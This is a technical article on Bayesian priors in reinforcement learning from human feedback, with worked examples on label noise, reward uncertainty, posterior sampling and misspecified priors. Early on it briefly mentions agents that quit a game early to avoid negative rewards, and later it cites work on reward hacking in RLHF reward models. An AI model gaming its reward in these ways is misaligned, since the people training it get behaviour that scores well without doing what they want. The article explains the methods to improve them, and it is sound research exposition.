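# Bayesian priors in reinforcement learning from human feedback

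## Human feedback, priors and Bayes' rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an artificial agent on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a numerical score that an engineer specifies in advance. Researchers have applied it to video games, simulated robots and image generators, and developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use it as a stage of training. A Bayesian prior is a learner's probability distribution over an unknown quantity before it sees new data. Using a prior in RLHF means specifying beforehand how plausible different rewards, environments or behaviours are, then updating those probabilities with Bayes' rule as each label arrives.

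The motive for using priors is mostly practical. Human judgements cost money, and the people who give them get tired, misread things and disagree with one another. A learner that treats its first few labels as correct can learn something far from what people want, and later stages of training tend to amplify the mistake.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning needs a formal picture of an agent acting over time, and the usual one is the Markov decision process. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that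 the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The goal is a policy with the highest expected return, but the reward function R is often hard to specify. Nobody can easily write one down for a robot that helps around the house, and a badly chosen one can cause odd behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early because staying in it risked negative rewards. RLHF does not assume that R is available and relies instead on a person's answers to questions about behaviour.

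The work starts with collecting comparisons. In a game, the person watches two short clips of the agent playing and picks the better one. With a language model, the person reads two responses to the same prompt. (The decision process still applies to text. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action adds the next token, a word or a piece of one.)

Next comes the reward model, which gives each clip or response a score. To connect scores with choices, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

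P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Ordinary training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood.

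In the last step, the policy produces new behaviour, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy (the model as it stood before this step). In the general scheme that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, reward learning and policy training alternate, so that people also judge the newer policy's behaviour. This matters because a reward model that predicts people's comparisons well can still lead to a poor policy when it is used for training.

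### Bayes' rule and imaginary observations

Maximum likelihood returns the one setting of the reward parameters that fits the choices best. Bayes' rule keeps every setting in play and assigns each a probability. Write θ for the parameters and D for the comparisons collected so far:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(θ) is the prior. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed choices if θ were true. Under Bradley-Terry, with independent labels, it is a product with one factor for each comparison. The posterior, p(θ | D), serves as the prior for the next batch of labels. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large model, so much of the field consists of approximations.

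Bayes' rule requires assumptions about the prior and the likelihood, and either can be wrong. In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) argue that the risk is worth accepting when data are limited, because a prior keeps a few data points from pulling the estimate far from the true parameters. They also list choosing a suitable representation for prior information among the method's main difficulties.

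Let p be the unknown probability that a user approves when an assistant asks a clarifying question before answering. A convenient prior for p is the Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1−p)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α+β). After n labels, x of them favourable, Bayes' rule gives the posterior Beta(α+x, β+n−x). The update adds the number of favourable labels to α and the number of unfavourable labels to β, so α and β act like counts of imaginary earlier labels. For example, a Beta(8, 2) prior has the same effect on the posterior mean as ten extra labels, eight of them favourable.

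| Real labels | Favourable | Raw frequency | Distribution for p | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | Beta(9, 6) | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | Beta(28, 82) | 28/110 ≈ 0.25 | 0.04 |

With five labels the ten imaginary observations hold two thirds of the weight, and the mean stays at 0.60 although the raw frequency is 0.20. With a hundred labels they hold one eleventh, and the data nearly settle the matter. (The standard deviation does not fall after the first five labels, because those labels conflict with the prior.)

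Whether the prior helped depends on the true approval rate. If 80% of users approve, the first five labels were unrepresentative and the prior reduced the error. If only 20% approve, the raw frequency was exactly right and the prior made the estimate 0.4 too high. A prior's strength matters as well as its mean. Beta(80, 20) has the same mean of 0.8 but is equivalent to a hundred imaginary observations, so after a hundred real labels, 20 of them favourable, the posterior mean would still be 0.50.

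### Sparse labels and noisy labels

Feedback is sparse when few labels bear on the question at hand, and noisy when any given label may be wrong. Even a large dataset can be sparse. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, uses preference datasets of between about 62,000 and 273,000 training pairs, far fewer than the prompts a language model might receive and the responses it might produce.

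In the example above, each label was a fair sample of users' opinions. Suppose instead that either response A or response B is better, and that each label is wrong with probability 0.3. A label in favour of A then has probability 0.7 if A is better and 0.3 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each label for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each label against A divides them by 7/3.

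A learner starts with prior odds of 4 to 1 for A, a probability of 0.8, and receives labels with an error rate of 0.3. One label against A lowers the probability to 0.63, so the learner should still favour A. A second lowers it to 0.42. After a third, the odds are 4 × (3/7)³, about 0.31 to 1, and the probability is about 0.24. If the error rate were 0.05, a single label against A would lower the probability to 0.17, further than three labels do at an error rate of 0.3. At an error rate of 0.5, a label has no effect.

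Asking the same question many times can overcome random noise. Of a hundred labels on the same pair, about 70 would be right and 30 wrong, and the surplus of 40 would multiply the odds in favor of the right answer by more than a hundred trillion. Sparseness can be overcome only by collecting labels on questions that nobody has asked yet, or by having a prior about how the answers to different questions are related.

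This arithmetic assumes a single known error rate and independent errors. The Bradley-Terry model sensibly replaces the single rate with one that falls as the reward gap grows, from 0.3 at a gap of 0.85 to below 0.05 at a gap of 3. It doesn't account for an annotator who also clicks at random on clear cases. Independence is harder to defend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists errors that many annotators share, including a preference for longer answers and for fluent but false answers. Three labels from annotators who share a preference for length are worth little more than one, so multiplying the odds by 7/3 for each label overstates the evidence.

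Estimates of label noise vary widely between real datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an automatic tool for finding suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. These figures are not confirmed error rates, because no person checked whether the flagged labels were mistakes. If they were error rates on a two-way choice, one label would multiply the odds that the chosen response is better by 68 in PKU-SafeRLHF and by about 1.1 in SHP.

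Some apparent errors in human feedback may not be mistakes. One user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that in such cases there may be no single correct preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that on value-laden questions annotators often have no settled preference to report and make up an answer on the spot. In experiments with two datasets, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that fall evenly on both sides would mostly cancel in an average, so a shift of that size suggests a more systematic problem, which more labels of the same sort would not fix. However, leaving annotators out also changes whose values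 the average reflects.

### Label noise and epistemic uncertainty

A reward model might predict a 0.5 probability that people will prefer A to B when a thousand people have compared such answers and split evenly, or when nobody has ever labelled anything like them. Another label would add much information only in the second case, which is also the only one where the true probability is likely to be far from 0.5.

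The even split is label noise, the randomness in human judgements that remains however many labels one collects. Ignorance for lack of labels is epistemic uncertainty, and further labels reduce it. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way of separating them. For a pair X and its label Y (1 if the person prefers A, otherwise 0), the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y | X) = Var_θ(E[Y | X, θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | X, θ])

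The Var_θ term is epistemic. It measures how much the predicted preference changes as θ ranges over the posterior. The other term is the variance that would remain if θ were known exactly. In the Beta example, the epistemic share of the total is 1/(α+β+1), which is 9% under the Beta(8, 2) prior and less than 1% after the hundred labels, when almost all the variance comes from disagreement among users.

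Researchers decide which parts of a preference model to treat as noisy. In the Bradley-Terry model as most researchers use it, each response has one fixed reward and only the person's choice is random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model's internal representation of a response is also random, to allow for ambiguous preferences, and a separate distribution over the final layer's weights represents the model's own uncertainty.

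Ordinary training does not measure epistemic uncertainty. It searches for the single best θ and discards the rest, including settings that fit the comparisons almost as well but would score a new response quite differently. This is easy to miss because the finished model still produces probabilities. But a prediction of 0.7 is only an estimate of how often people would choose A, and it looks the same whether it is based on ten comparisons or ten thousand.

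Adding a prior does not provide a measure of uncertainty if training still returns only the most probable θ. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, this θ minimises the usual training loss plus a penalty on large weights, which many engineers add anyway. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates the uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior. The Gaussian is narrow where the posterior falls away steeply and wide where it is flat. To reduce computation, the paper applies this only to a final component of about 512 parameters on top of an unchanged language model. Others train an ensemble of reward models and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

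Preference labels usually omit the annotator's confidence, so an annotator who is 51% sure that A is better and one who is 99% sure both record "A preferred". *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that discarding this information makes reward models poorly calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities do not match observed frequencies. It recommends keeping the annotator's confidence and training on it.

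### Where a prior can sit

The prior most relevant to human feedback is one over the reward. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied such a prior to demonstrations, where the learner watches an expert act and infers the expert's reward function. Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which one action leads to any of three states at random, and a high reward on any one of the three would explain the behaviour equally well. They therefore computed a distribution over reward functions to represent this uncertainty. Their likelihood makes an action exponentially more probable the higher its long-run value, with a parameter for how far to trust the expert. With only two options, this rule has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model, so it needs little change to handle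 comparisons instead of demonstrations.

The priors encode fairly ordinary knowledge. If most states have no reward, a distribution peaked at zero is suitable. For a planning problem with a few valuable goals, a distribution with peaks at the low and high ends is suitable. The prior used for a dungeon game links the rewards of similar situations, because whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure.

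A prior can also be defined over policies, describing which behaviour is plausible before any feedback arrives. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues discuss priors over policies, and over the long-run values from which an agent derives its policy, for problems too large to model explicitly. In language models, the reference policy serves as the prior, and training with the KL penalty can be interpreted exactly as a Bayesian update of it.

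The last place for a prior is the transition probabilities, which describe how the environment responds to actions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use an online shop as their running example. The shop does not know how customers will react to its suggestions, but it can reasonably assume from the start that someone who has just put one brand in the basket is more likely to want more of the same brand. A model that is only writing a response has no transitions to learn, since the next state is always the old text plus the new token. For a robot, a game or a shop, the agent may have to learn the transitions and the reward at the same time.

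## Exact updates and guarantees in small Markov models

When a Markov decision process has only a few states and actions, a computer can compute many of the Bayesian updates exactly, and researchers can prove how quickly the learner's behaviour improves. The learner holds one prior over the transitions and another over the rewards, and updates each with different evidence.

### Counting transitions

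The usual prior over transitions is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Each state-action pair has its own Dirichlet, with one parameter for every state that might come next. Whenever the agent takes that action in that state, it adds 1 to the parameter of the state it reaches. The estimated probability of a next state is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters for that pair.

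Suppose an action can lead to either of two states and the prior is Dirichlet(1, 1), which makes every split of the probability equally plausible. The agent takes the action three times and lands in the first state each time. The posterior is Dirichlet(4, 1), with mean probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. Raw frequencies would give 1 and 0, and a planner that used them would treat the second state as unreachable.

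Setting every Dirichlet parameter to 1 becomes a strong prior as the number of states grows. With ten possible next states, it is equivalent to adding ten imaginary moves, one to each state, so three real moves to the first state raise its probability only to 4/13, or 0.31. With every parameter at 0.1, the same three moves raise it to 3.1/4, or 0.78. Small parameters suit systems in which each action leads to only a few states.

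None of this needs a person, because the agent sees where each action takes it. Rewards are harder to learn.

### Rewards from comparisons

When a person prefers one trajectory to another, they give a single bit about the whole sequence, which doesn't show which steps made the difference. Identifying those steps is called credit assignment. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) treat it as a regression problem. They describe each trajectory by its visit counts, the number of times it passes through each state-action pair. If each pair k has an unknown reward w_k, and a trajectory is worth the sum of its rewards, then trajectory B's worth minus trajectory A's is w·x, where x is B's visit counts minus A's.

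The label y is +1/2 if the person prefers B and −1/2 if the person prefers A. In place of the Bradley-Terry model, the theory uses a linear link:

P(B preferred to A) = 1/2 + w·x

The expected value of y is then exactly w·x, as in ordinary linear regression. With a Gaussian prior N(m₀, V₀) on the weights, and treating the noise as Gaussian with variance σ², one comparison gives a Gaussian posterior with

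V = (V₀⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ²)⁻¹ and m = V(V₀⁻¹m₀ + xy/σ²).

Suppose two weights have the prior N(0, I), meaning they are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. B passes through the first state-action pair once more than A does and the second once less, so x = (1, −1). The noise variance is 1/4, the variance of a label that is equally likely to be +1/2 or −1/2. The person prefers B.

| Quantity | Before the label | After the label |
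|---|---|---|
| Mean of w₁ | 0 | 2/9 |
| Mean of w₂ | 0 | −2/9 |
| Variance of each weight | 1 | 5/9 |
| Variance of w₁ − w₂ | 2 | 2/9 |
| Variance of w₁ + w₂ | 2 | 2 |

The label cuts the variance of the difference by a factor of nine and leaves the variance of the sum at 2. A thousand more comparisons of the same two trajectories would shrink the variance of the difference almost to zero without changing the variance of the sum. Comparisons give information only about differences, so the learner's belief about the sum comes from the prior.

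If people only compare clips of equal length, their labels provide no evidence about whether a constant has been added to every reward. This is often harmless, because when all trajectories have the same length, the constant changes every total equally and the best policy stays the same. It matters if the agent can later decide when to stop, since a positive constant favors continuing as long as possible and a negative one favors finishing quickly.

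The example also shows that predictions can depend heavily on the prior's width. After one label the expected difference is 4/9, so the predicted probability that the person would prefer B again is 17/18, or 0.94, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one label. The linear link gives a valid probability only when w·x lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and the prior N(0, I) puts about 72% of its probability outside that range. With a prior variance of 1/16 on each weight, the same label would give a more moderate prediction of 2/3.

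A Bradley-Terry likelihood keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, but its product with a Gaussian prior is not Gaussian, so the simple formulas for m and V no longer apply.

### Rewards from demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations instead of comparisons, has the same difficulty. The likelihood that Ramachandran and Amir use is proportional to exp(αQ*), where Q* is the long-run value of taking an action and then behaving optimally, and α is the degree of trust in the expert. Finding Q* requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward function, and the posterior has no closed form.

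The PolicyWalk algorithm approximates the posterior over reward functions with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, it proposes a small change to the rewards. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability, and accepts any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels in this ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. To save computation, PolicyWalk keeps the best policy for the current rewards and replans only when a proposed change makes some other action better than the one the policy chooses.

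For a uniform prior and N states, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk gets within ε of the posterior in on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They don't consider this a real restriction, because rescaling the rewards afterwards doesn't change the best policy. However, if α stays fixed while the rewards shrink, the modelled expert's choices become closer to random as N grows. Increasing α to compensate makes the bound on the number of steps grow exponentially with N.

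In experiments on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies closer to the truth than a non-Bayesian algorithm from 2000. The simulated experts were imperfect, since one had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The true rewards came from Gaussian distributions while the learner used a uniform prior, so the result did not depend on an exactly correct prior.

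*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, a newer sampler that samples long-run values and derives the rewards from them, so it doesn't need to plan again for each candidate reward function. It scales better than PolicyWalk in problems with discrete states and also handles continuous states. Variational inference is a faster alternative that picks a family of distributions in advance and finds the member closest to the posterior. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers tried a variational method but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for deciding which demonstrations to request. They used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead, restarting the sampling after each new demonstration.

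A learner with a posterior over rewards still needs a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with known transitions, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss under the posterior, so the learner doesn't need to plan separately for every plausible reward. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report Choi and Kim's (2011) objection that the mean includes reward functions that fit the demonstrations badly, so its optimal policy may contradict what the expert did. Choi and Kim prefer the single most probable reward function, whereas Ramachandran and Amir had argued that a single peak poorly represents a posterior with several peaks. The two sides have somewhat different aims, since a policy can have the lowest expected loss without reproducing the demonstrations.

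### Acting while still learning

The theorem about the mean reward applies to an agent that has finished learning. An agent that expects more feedback also has reason to try actions that look mediocre now, because what it learns may improve its later choices.

In principle, an agent can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to experiment. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which makes the agent's beliefs part of the state. For unknown transitions, the enlarged state consists of the physical state and all the Dirichlet counts. The agent can calculate how each move changes both, so planning in the enlarged process automatically weighs the information an action brings against the reward it gives up.

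The size of this process is a problem. If every state can follow every other, the number of enlarged states the agent might reach after t steps is the number of physical states raised to the power t. With five physical states, that is about 9.8 million after ten steps and 95 trillion after twenty. Unknown rewards enlarge the process further, because the state must then also include the mean and covariance of the reward weights.

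Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper, avoids planning over beliefs. The agent draws one complete model from the posterior, finds the best policy for that model, follows it for an episode, and then updates the posterior. It therefore chooses each policy with exactly the probability that the policy is the best one, given the evidence so far. When the posterior is wide, the agent draws very different models from one episode to the next and so tries different policies. As the posterior narrows, the policies vary less.

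### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues adapted posterior sampling to comparisons. Their algorithm starts with a Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair and a Gaussian prior over the reward weights, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a set of transition probabilities and a set of rewards, and compute the best policy for them by value iteration, a standard planning method.
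2. Do the same again with fresh, independent draws, to get a second policy.
3. Run each policy once, to get two trajectories.
4. Ask the person which trajectory is better.
5. Add the observed moves to the Dirichlet counts, and update the reward weights with the difference in visit counts and the label.

The comparison is useful because the two draws tend to differ where the learner is uncertain, which sends the agent to different places. Once the learner is nearly certain, both draws usually give the same policy, and the person is mostly choosing between two runs of the policy the learner already estimates to be best.

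The main theorem concerns regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and what the learner's policies earned, with both trajectories of every pair counted. For S states, A actions and T steps taken in all, the expected regret grows asymptotically at the rate

S√(2AT log A),

with probability 1 − δ for a chosen δ. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step tends to zero. According to Novoseller and colleagues, it was the first such guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences.

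Novoseller and colleagues first show that the learner eventually finds the best policy. If it stopped visiting some state-action pair, its belief about the reward there would stay wide, and it would eventually draw a reward high enough to make it return. They then divide the squared regret in a round by the information that the round provides about which policy is best, and show that this ratio is at most SA/2 in the limit. Because the number of policies is finite, the amount to learn about which is best is also finite, and this limits the total regret. They prove the bound first with one of the two policies drawn from a fixed distribution, and then extend it to the case where both are changing.

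Novoseller and colleagues state that the sampled rewards converge to the true ones. This can hold only up to a constant added to every reward, because, as in the worked example, comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot determine that constant. The best policy does not depend on this constant.

The theorem also assumes that a trajectory's value is a plain sum over its steps, which excludes a person who judges a clip mainly by how it ends. It requires the linear link and a known limit on the size of the reward vector. The algorithm draws rewards from a wider distribution than the posterior in the worked example, because the proof multiplies the covariance by a safety factor. With a limit of 1 on the reward vector, δ = 0.05 and the most cautious noise constant the paper allows, the variance of w₁ − w₂ after one label would be about 8.9, compared with 2/9 under the exact update.

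The result is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for any particular number of labels. Even if the formula held from the start, it would be uninformative at first. The linear link keeps the difference in worth between any two trajectories below 1/2, so no learner can lose more than 1 per comparison. In a problem with six states and two actions, the formula falls below this trivial limit only after about 200 comparisons per trajectory step, or 10,000 comparisons for 50-step trajectories.

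The simulations give a better idea of how the method performs in practice. Novoseller and colleagues used three environments:

- RiverSwim, with six states and two actions, where a small reward is easy to find and a larger one lies farther away;
- random decision processes with ten states and five actions;
- Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

A program generated the preferences by comparing total rewards and adding noise. Over 100 runs of each method, the algorithm clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and came close to a version of posterior sampling that received the numerical reward at every step. It also worked when the labels came from a logistic model, although the regression assumes a linear one. Gaussian processes, a more flexible reward model, often performed even better, but there was no complete proof for them.

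Somewhat surprisingly, most versions of the algorithm did best in RiverSwim with the second-lowest level of label noise. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly perfect labels make it harder to get away from the small, easy reward. Occasional wrong labels apparently help the algorithm explore.

### Starting from old preferences

Developers of generative models usually have old preference labels before they collect new ones. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses these old labels to build the prior. The learner starts with a Gaussian over the reward weights and Dirichlets over the transitions, updates both on the old data, and uses the resulting posterior as its prior for the new round of collection.

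How far the old labels should move the prior depends on the rater's competence, which the model describes with two numbers, β and λ. β is the steepness of the Bradley-Terry curve. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at a very high β the rater always picks the option that seems better to them. λ measures how well the rater knows the true reward. The rater acts on a personal version of the reward vector, drawn from a Gaussian around the true one with standard deviation 1/λ. The distinction is useful because collecting many labels averages out the random errors from a low β but not the consistent errors from a low λ.

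Old trajectories can be informative even without their labels. If a reasonably competent agent produced them, the states it chose to visit are evidence about where the rewards are, much as in inverse reinforcement learning.

In the new phase the learner again draws two models, runs a policy for each and asks for a comparison. Its objective is different, though. It can behave as badly as it likes while it learns, and only the policy it delivers at the end counts. The shortfall of that final policy is the simple regret. For K new comparisons and trajectories of H steps, Agnihotri and colleagues bound it at the order of √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithms. The full bound also contains a factor √δ₂, where δ₂ limits the probability that a policy estimated from the old data alone is a poor one. With N old comparisons, and γ as a limit on the rater's error rate,

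δ₂ = 2 exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4).

More old data and a better rater therefore both lower the bound quickly. If γ is 0.1, a hundred old comparisons bring δ₂ down to about 10⁻⁸. The formula does not contain the number of states or actions, yet it is hard to see how a hundred pairs of trajectories could reveal the best policy in a problem with thousands of states, most of which they never visit. Part of the explanation may be the assumption that the best policy has a positive chance of being in any given state at any given step. Agnihotri and colleagues also note that poor coverage in the old data makes the bound worse. The theorem is more reliable for predicting the direction of the effect than for deciding how many labels to buy.

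The exact update is intractable because this model uses Bradley-Terry, so the practical version of the algorithm approximates posterior sampling by refitting. For each draw, it keeps a random subset of the comparisons (each new one with probability 0.75, each old one with probability 0.6), shifts the prior by a random amount, and finds the most probable parameters. The spread of these estimates is used in place of the posterior.

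In RiverSwim and Mountain Car, regret fell as the simulated rater became more knowledgeable or more deliberate, and as the old dataset grew. The method also had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling, which started from the same old data. These results come from five runs per setting. The main algorithm needs values for β and λ, which a developer would have to estimate for real raters, and errors in those estimates are part of the wider problem of wrong noise models. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of over 500,000 human choices between generated images. They treated the steps by which a model turns noise into an image as the trajectory, and the method reached higher rewards than Dueling Posterior Sampling.

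### Choosing trajectories for information

Posterior sampling explores only as a by-product of its random draws. It never picks a policy because the resulting comparison would be informative. An early alternative in ordinary reinforcement learning, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace to Dearden and others in 1999, adds to each action's expected return an estimate of what one would gain by knowing its true value. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, bring a related idea to preference feedback. In each round their algorithm chooses the policy that maximises

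expected reward + c × information gained about the environment,

where c sets the price of information. They measure information as mutual information, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty.

Learning every detail of a large environment would be wasteful, since many details have no effect on which policy is good. Qi and colleagues therefore divide the possible environments into m groups, so that a group's members differ by at most ε in the value of a good policy, and the learner needs to find out only which group it is in. Over K rounds of H steps, the regret is at most

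α√(HK log m) + Kε + K₀.

Here α measures how widely values vary across states and is at most H + 1, and K₀ is a constant independent of K. For finite numbers of states and actions, the bound is of order H²√(SAK), again ignoring logarithms. It is smaller by a factor of √(SA) than the bound for an earlier information-directed algorithm that observes numerical rewards. Since a comparison contains less information than the rewards, the improvement must come from a tighter analysis, as Qi and colleagues also say.

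Some of the theorem's conditions are demanding. It holds only for sufficiently large K, and it assumes, rather than proves, that the posterior concentrates on the true environment. Both trajectories in a comparison have H steps, so a constant added to every reward cancels here too, and the assumption can hold only if the prior already excludes reward functions that differ only by such a constant. One of the two trajectories always comes from a fixed baseline policy, and the regret does not count that trajectory. The information term also includes the numerical rewards along the way, which the learner never observes. The proof appears to add up this information as though the learner had received it, which is a reason to treat the bound with some caution.

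| Method | What counts as regret | Order of the bound | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and colleagues | Both trajectories of every pair | S√(2AT log A) for T steps | Linear link; asymptotic only |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | The final policy | √(S²AH³/K) for K new comparisons, less with good old data | Bradley-Terry rater of known competence; best policy can reach every state |
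| Qi and colleagues | The chosen policy, without the baseline | H²√(SAK) for K comparisons | Posterior assumed to find the truth; large K |

The three bounds use different reward scales and count different losses, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. All three concern Bayesian regret, which is an average over problems drawn from the learner's own prior, so they are not guaranteed to hold if that prior is wrong.

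Dividing the environments into groups is itself hard to compute. Qi and colleagues give an approximate version that adds a bonus to the reward at each step, larger where the plausible environments disagree more about what happens next. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then do the planning, and the regret bound keeps the same order. Their case is a mathematical one, with no experiments in the main text. (Tests of information-directed queries in language models are a separate matter.)

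### Text as a special case

When a language model is only writing a response, appending a token is a deterministic transition, so no prior over transitions is needed. Posterior sampling then needs only a draw from the posterior over rewards and a policy that does well under it. Known transitions also remove the only reason that part of the analysis by Novoseller and colleagues is asymptotic, and they leave only the uncertainty about rewards contributing to m in the bound of Qi and colleagues. Treating a whole response as a single action makes H equal to 1. For a reward that is linear in d features, the bound of Qi and colleagues is then of order √(dK), ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the reward class.

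Even with known transitions, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, too many to keep visit counts for. A prior over rewards therefore has to apply to features that many responses share, such as the internal representations of a neural network. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin place a Gaussian over about 512 final parameters. It plays the same role as the Gaussian over w₁ and w₂, but with a logistic link instead of a linear one.

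If people always compare two responses to the same prompt, their labels still give only differences in reward, so they cannot determine a constant added to the reward of every response to that prompt. The constant does not affect which response is best, but it matters to a developer who compares scores across prompts, because the labels provide no common zero point. For example, a developer might discard every response that scores below a fixed threshold.

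The prior over policies also remains. Before any feedback, the reference policy gives fluent and relevant responses a much higher probability than random strings of tokens. A table of independent Gaussian weights does not encode this kind of knowledge.

Transitions are deterministic only while the model is writing. In a conversation, the next state also depends on what the user types, and when the model runs searches or code, it depends on the results. Agnihotri and colleagues chose to learn from whole trajectories with such exchanges in mind, since a user may be satisfied only after several turns. These transitions are uncertain, but users rarely type exactly the same message twice, so counting moves between states would teach the agent almost nothing.

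## Theory of a wrong prior or a wrong model of the human

The regret bounds for small decision processes are averages over problems drawn from the learner's own prior, and they assume that people produce labels as the likelihood describes. In practice a developer has to guess both the prior and the likelihood. More labels will correct a poor prior as long as it gives the true answer some probability. But if the prior rules out the true answer, or the likelihood misdescribes how people answer, more labels will not correct the error and can make the learner certain of something false.

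### Priors that labels can correct

Suppose response A is better than response B, but a learner starts with odds of a million to one against this. The learner correctly assumes that each label is wrong with probability 0.3. In ten labels, about seven favour A and three favour B, which multiplies the odds for A by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. It takes about 41 labels to bring the odds to even, and another 41 to reach a million to one in favour of A. But if the prior probability that A is better is exactly zero, it stays at zero however many labels the learner sees, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

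For a continuous unknown such as an approval rate, every single value has probability zero, so the probability near the truth matters instead. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives general conditions for independent observations from one fixed distribution. The prior must put enough probability close to the truth, and the set of candidate models must not be too complex for them to be told apart using the data. As observations accumulate, the posterior then puts nearly all its probability in an arbitrarily small region around the truth. This property is called consistency. A uniform prior between 0.5 and 1 fails the first condition if the true approval rate is 0.3.

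To correct a wrong prior, the labels must also carry information about what the prior gets wrong. Repeatedly comparing the same two trajectories never changed the belief about the sum of the two reward weights, so a wrong prior about that sum would survive any number of such labels. A wrong prior can also survive when the learner chooses its own queries. If the prior assigns a high probability to a behaviour having a low reward, the agent rarely tries it, so people rarely judge it.

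### The closest wrong answer

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined what a posterior does with large samples when the assumed model may be false. Under certain conditions it ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values, which may contain more than one point. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. For a two-way label, if people choose A with frequency q and a hypothesis predicts frequency p, the divergence is

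q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This divergence is the average log probability per label that the hypothesis loses by predicting p instead of q. On average, each label therefore raises the posterior odds of a hypothesis with a smaller divergence over one with a larger divergence.

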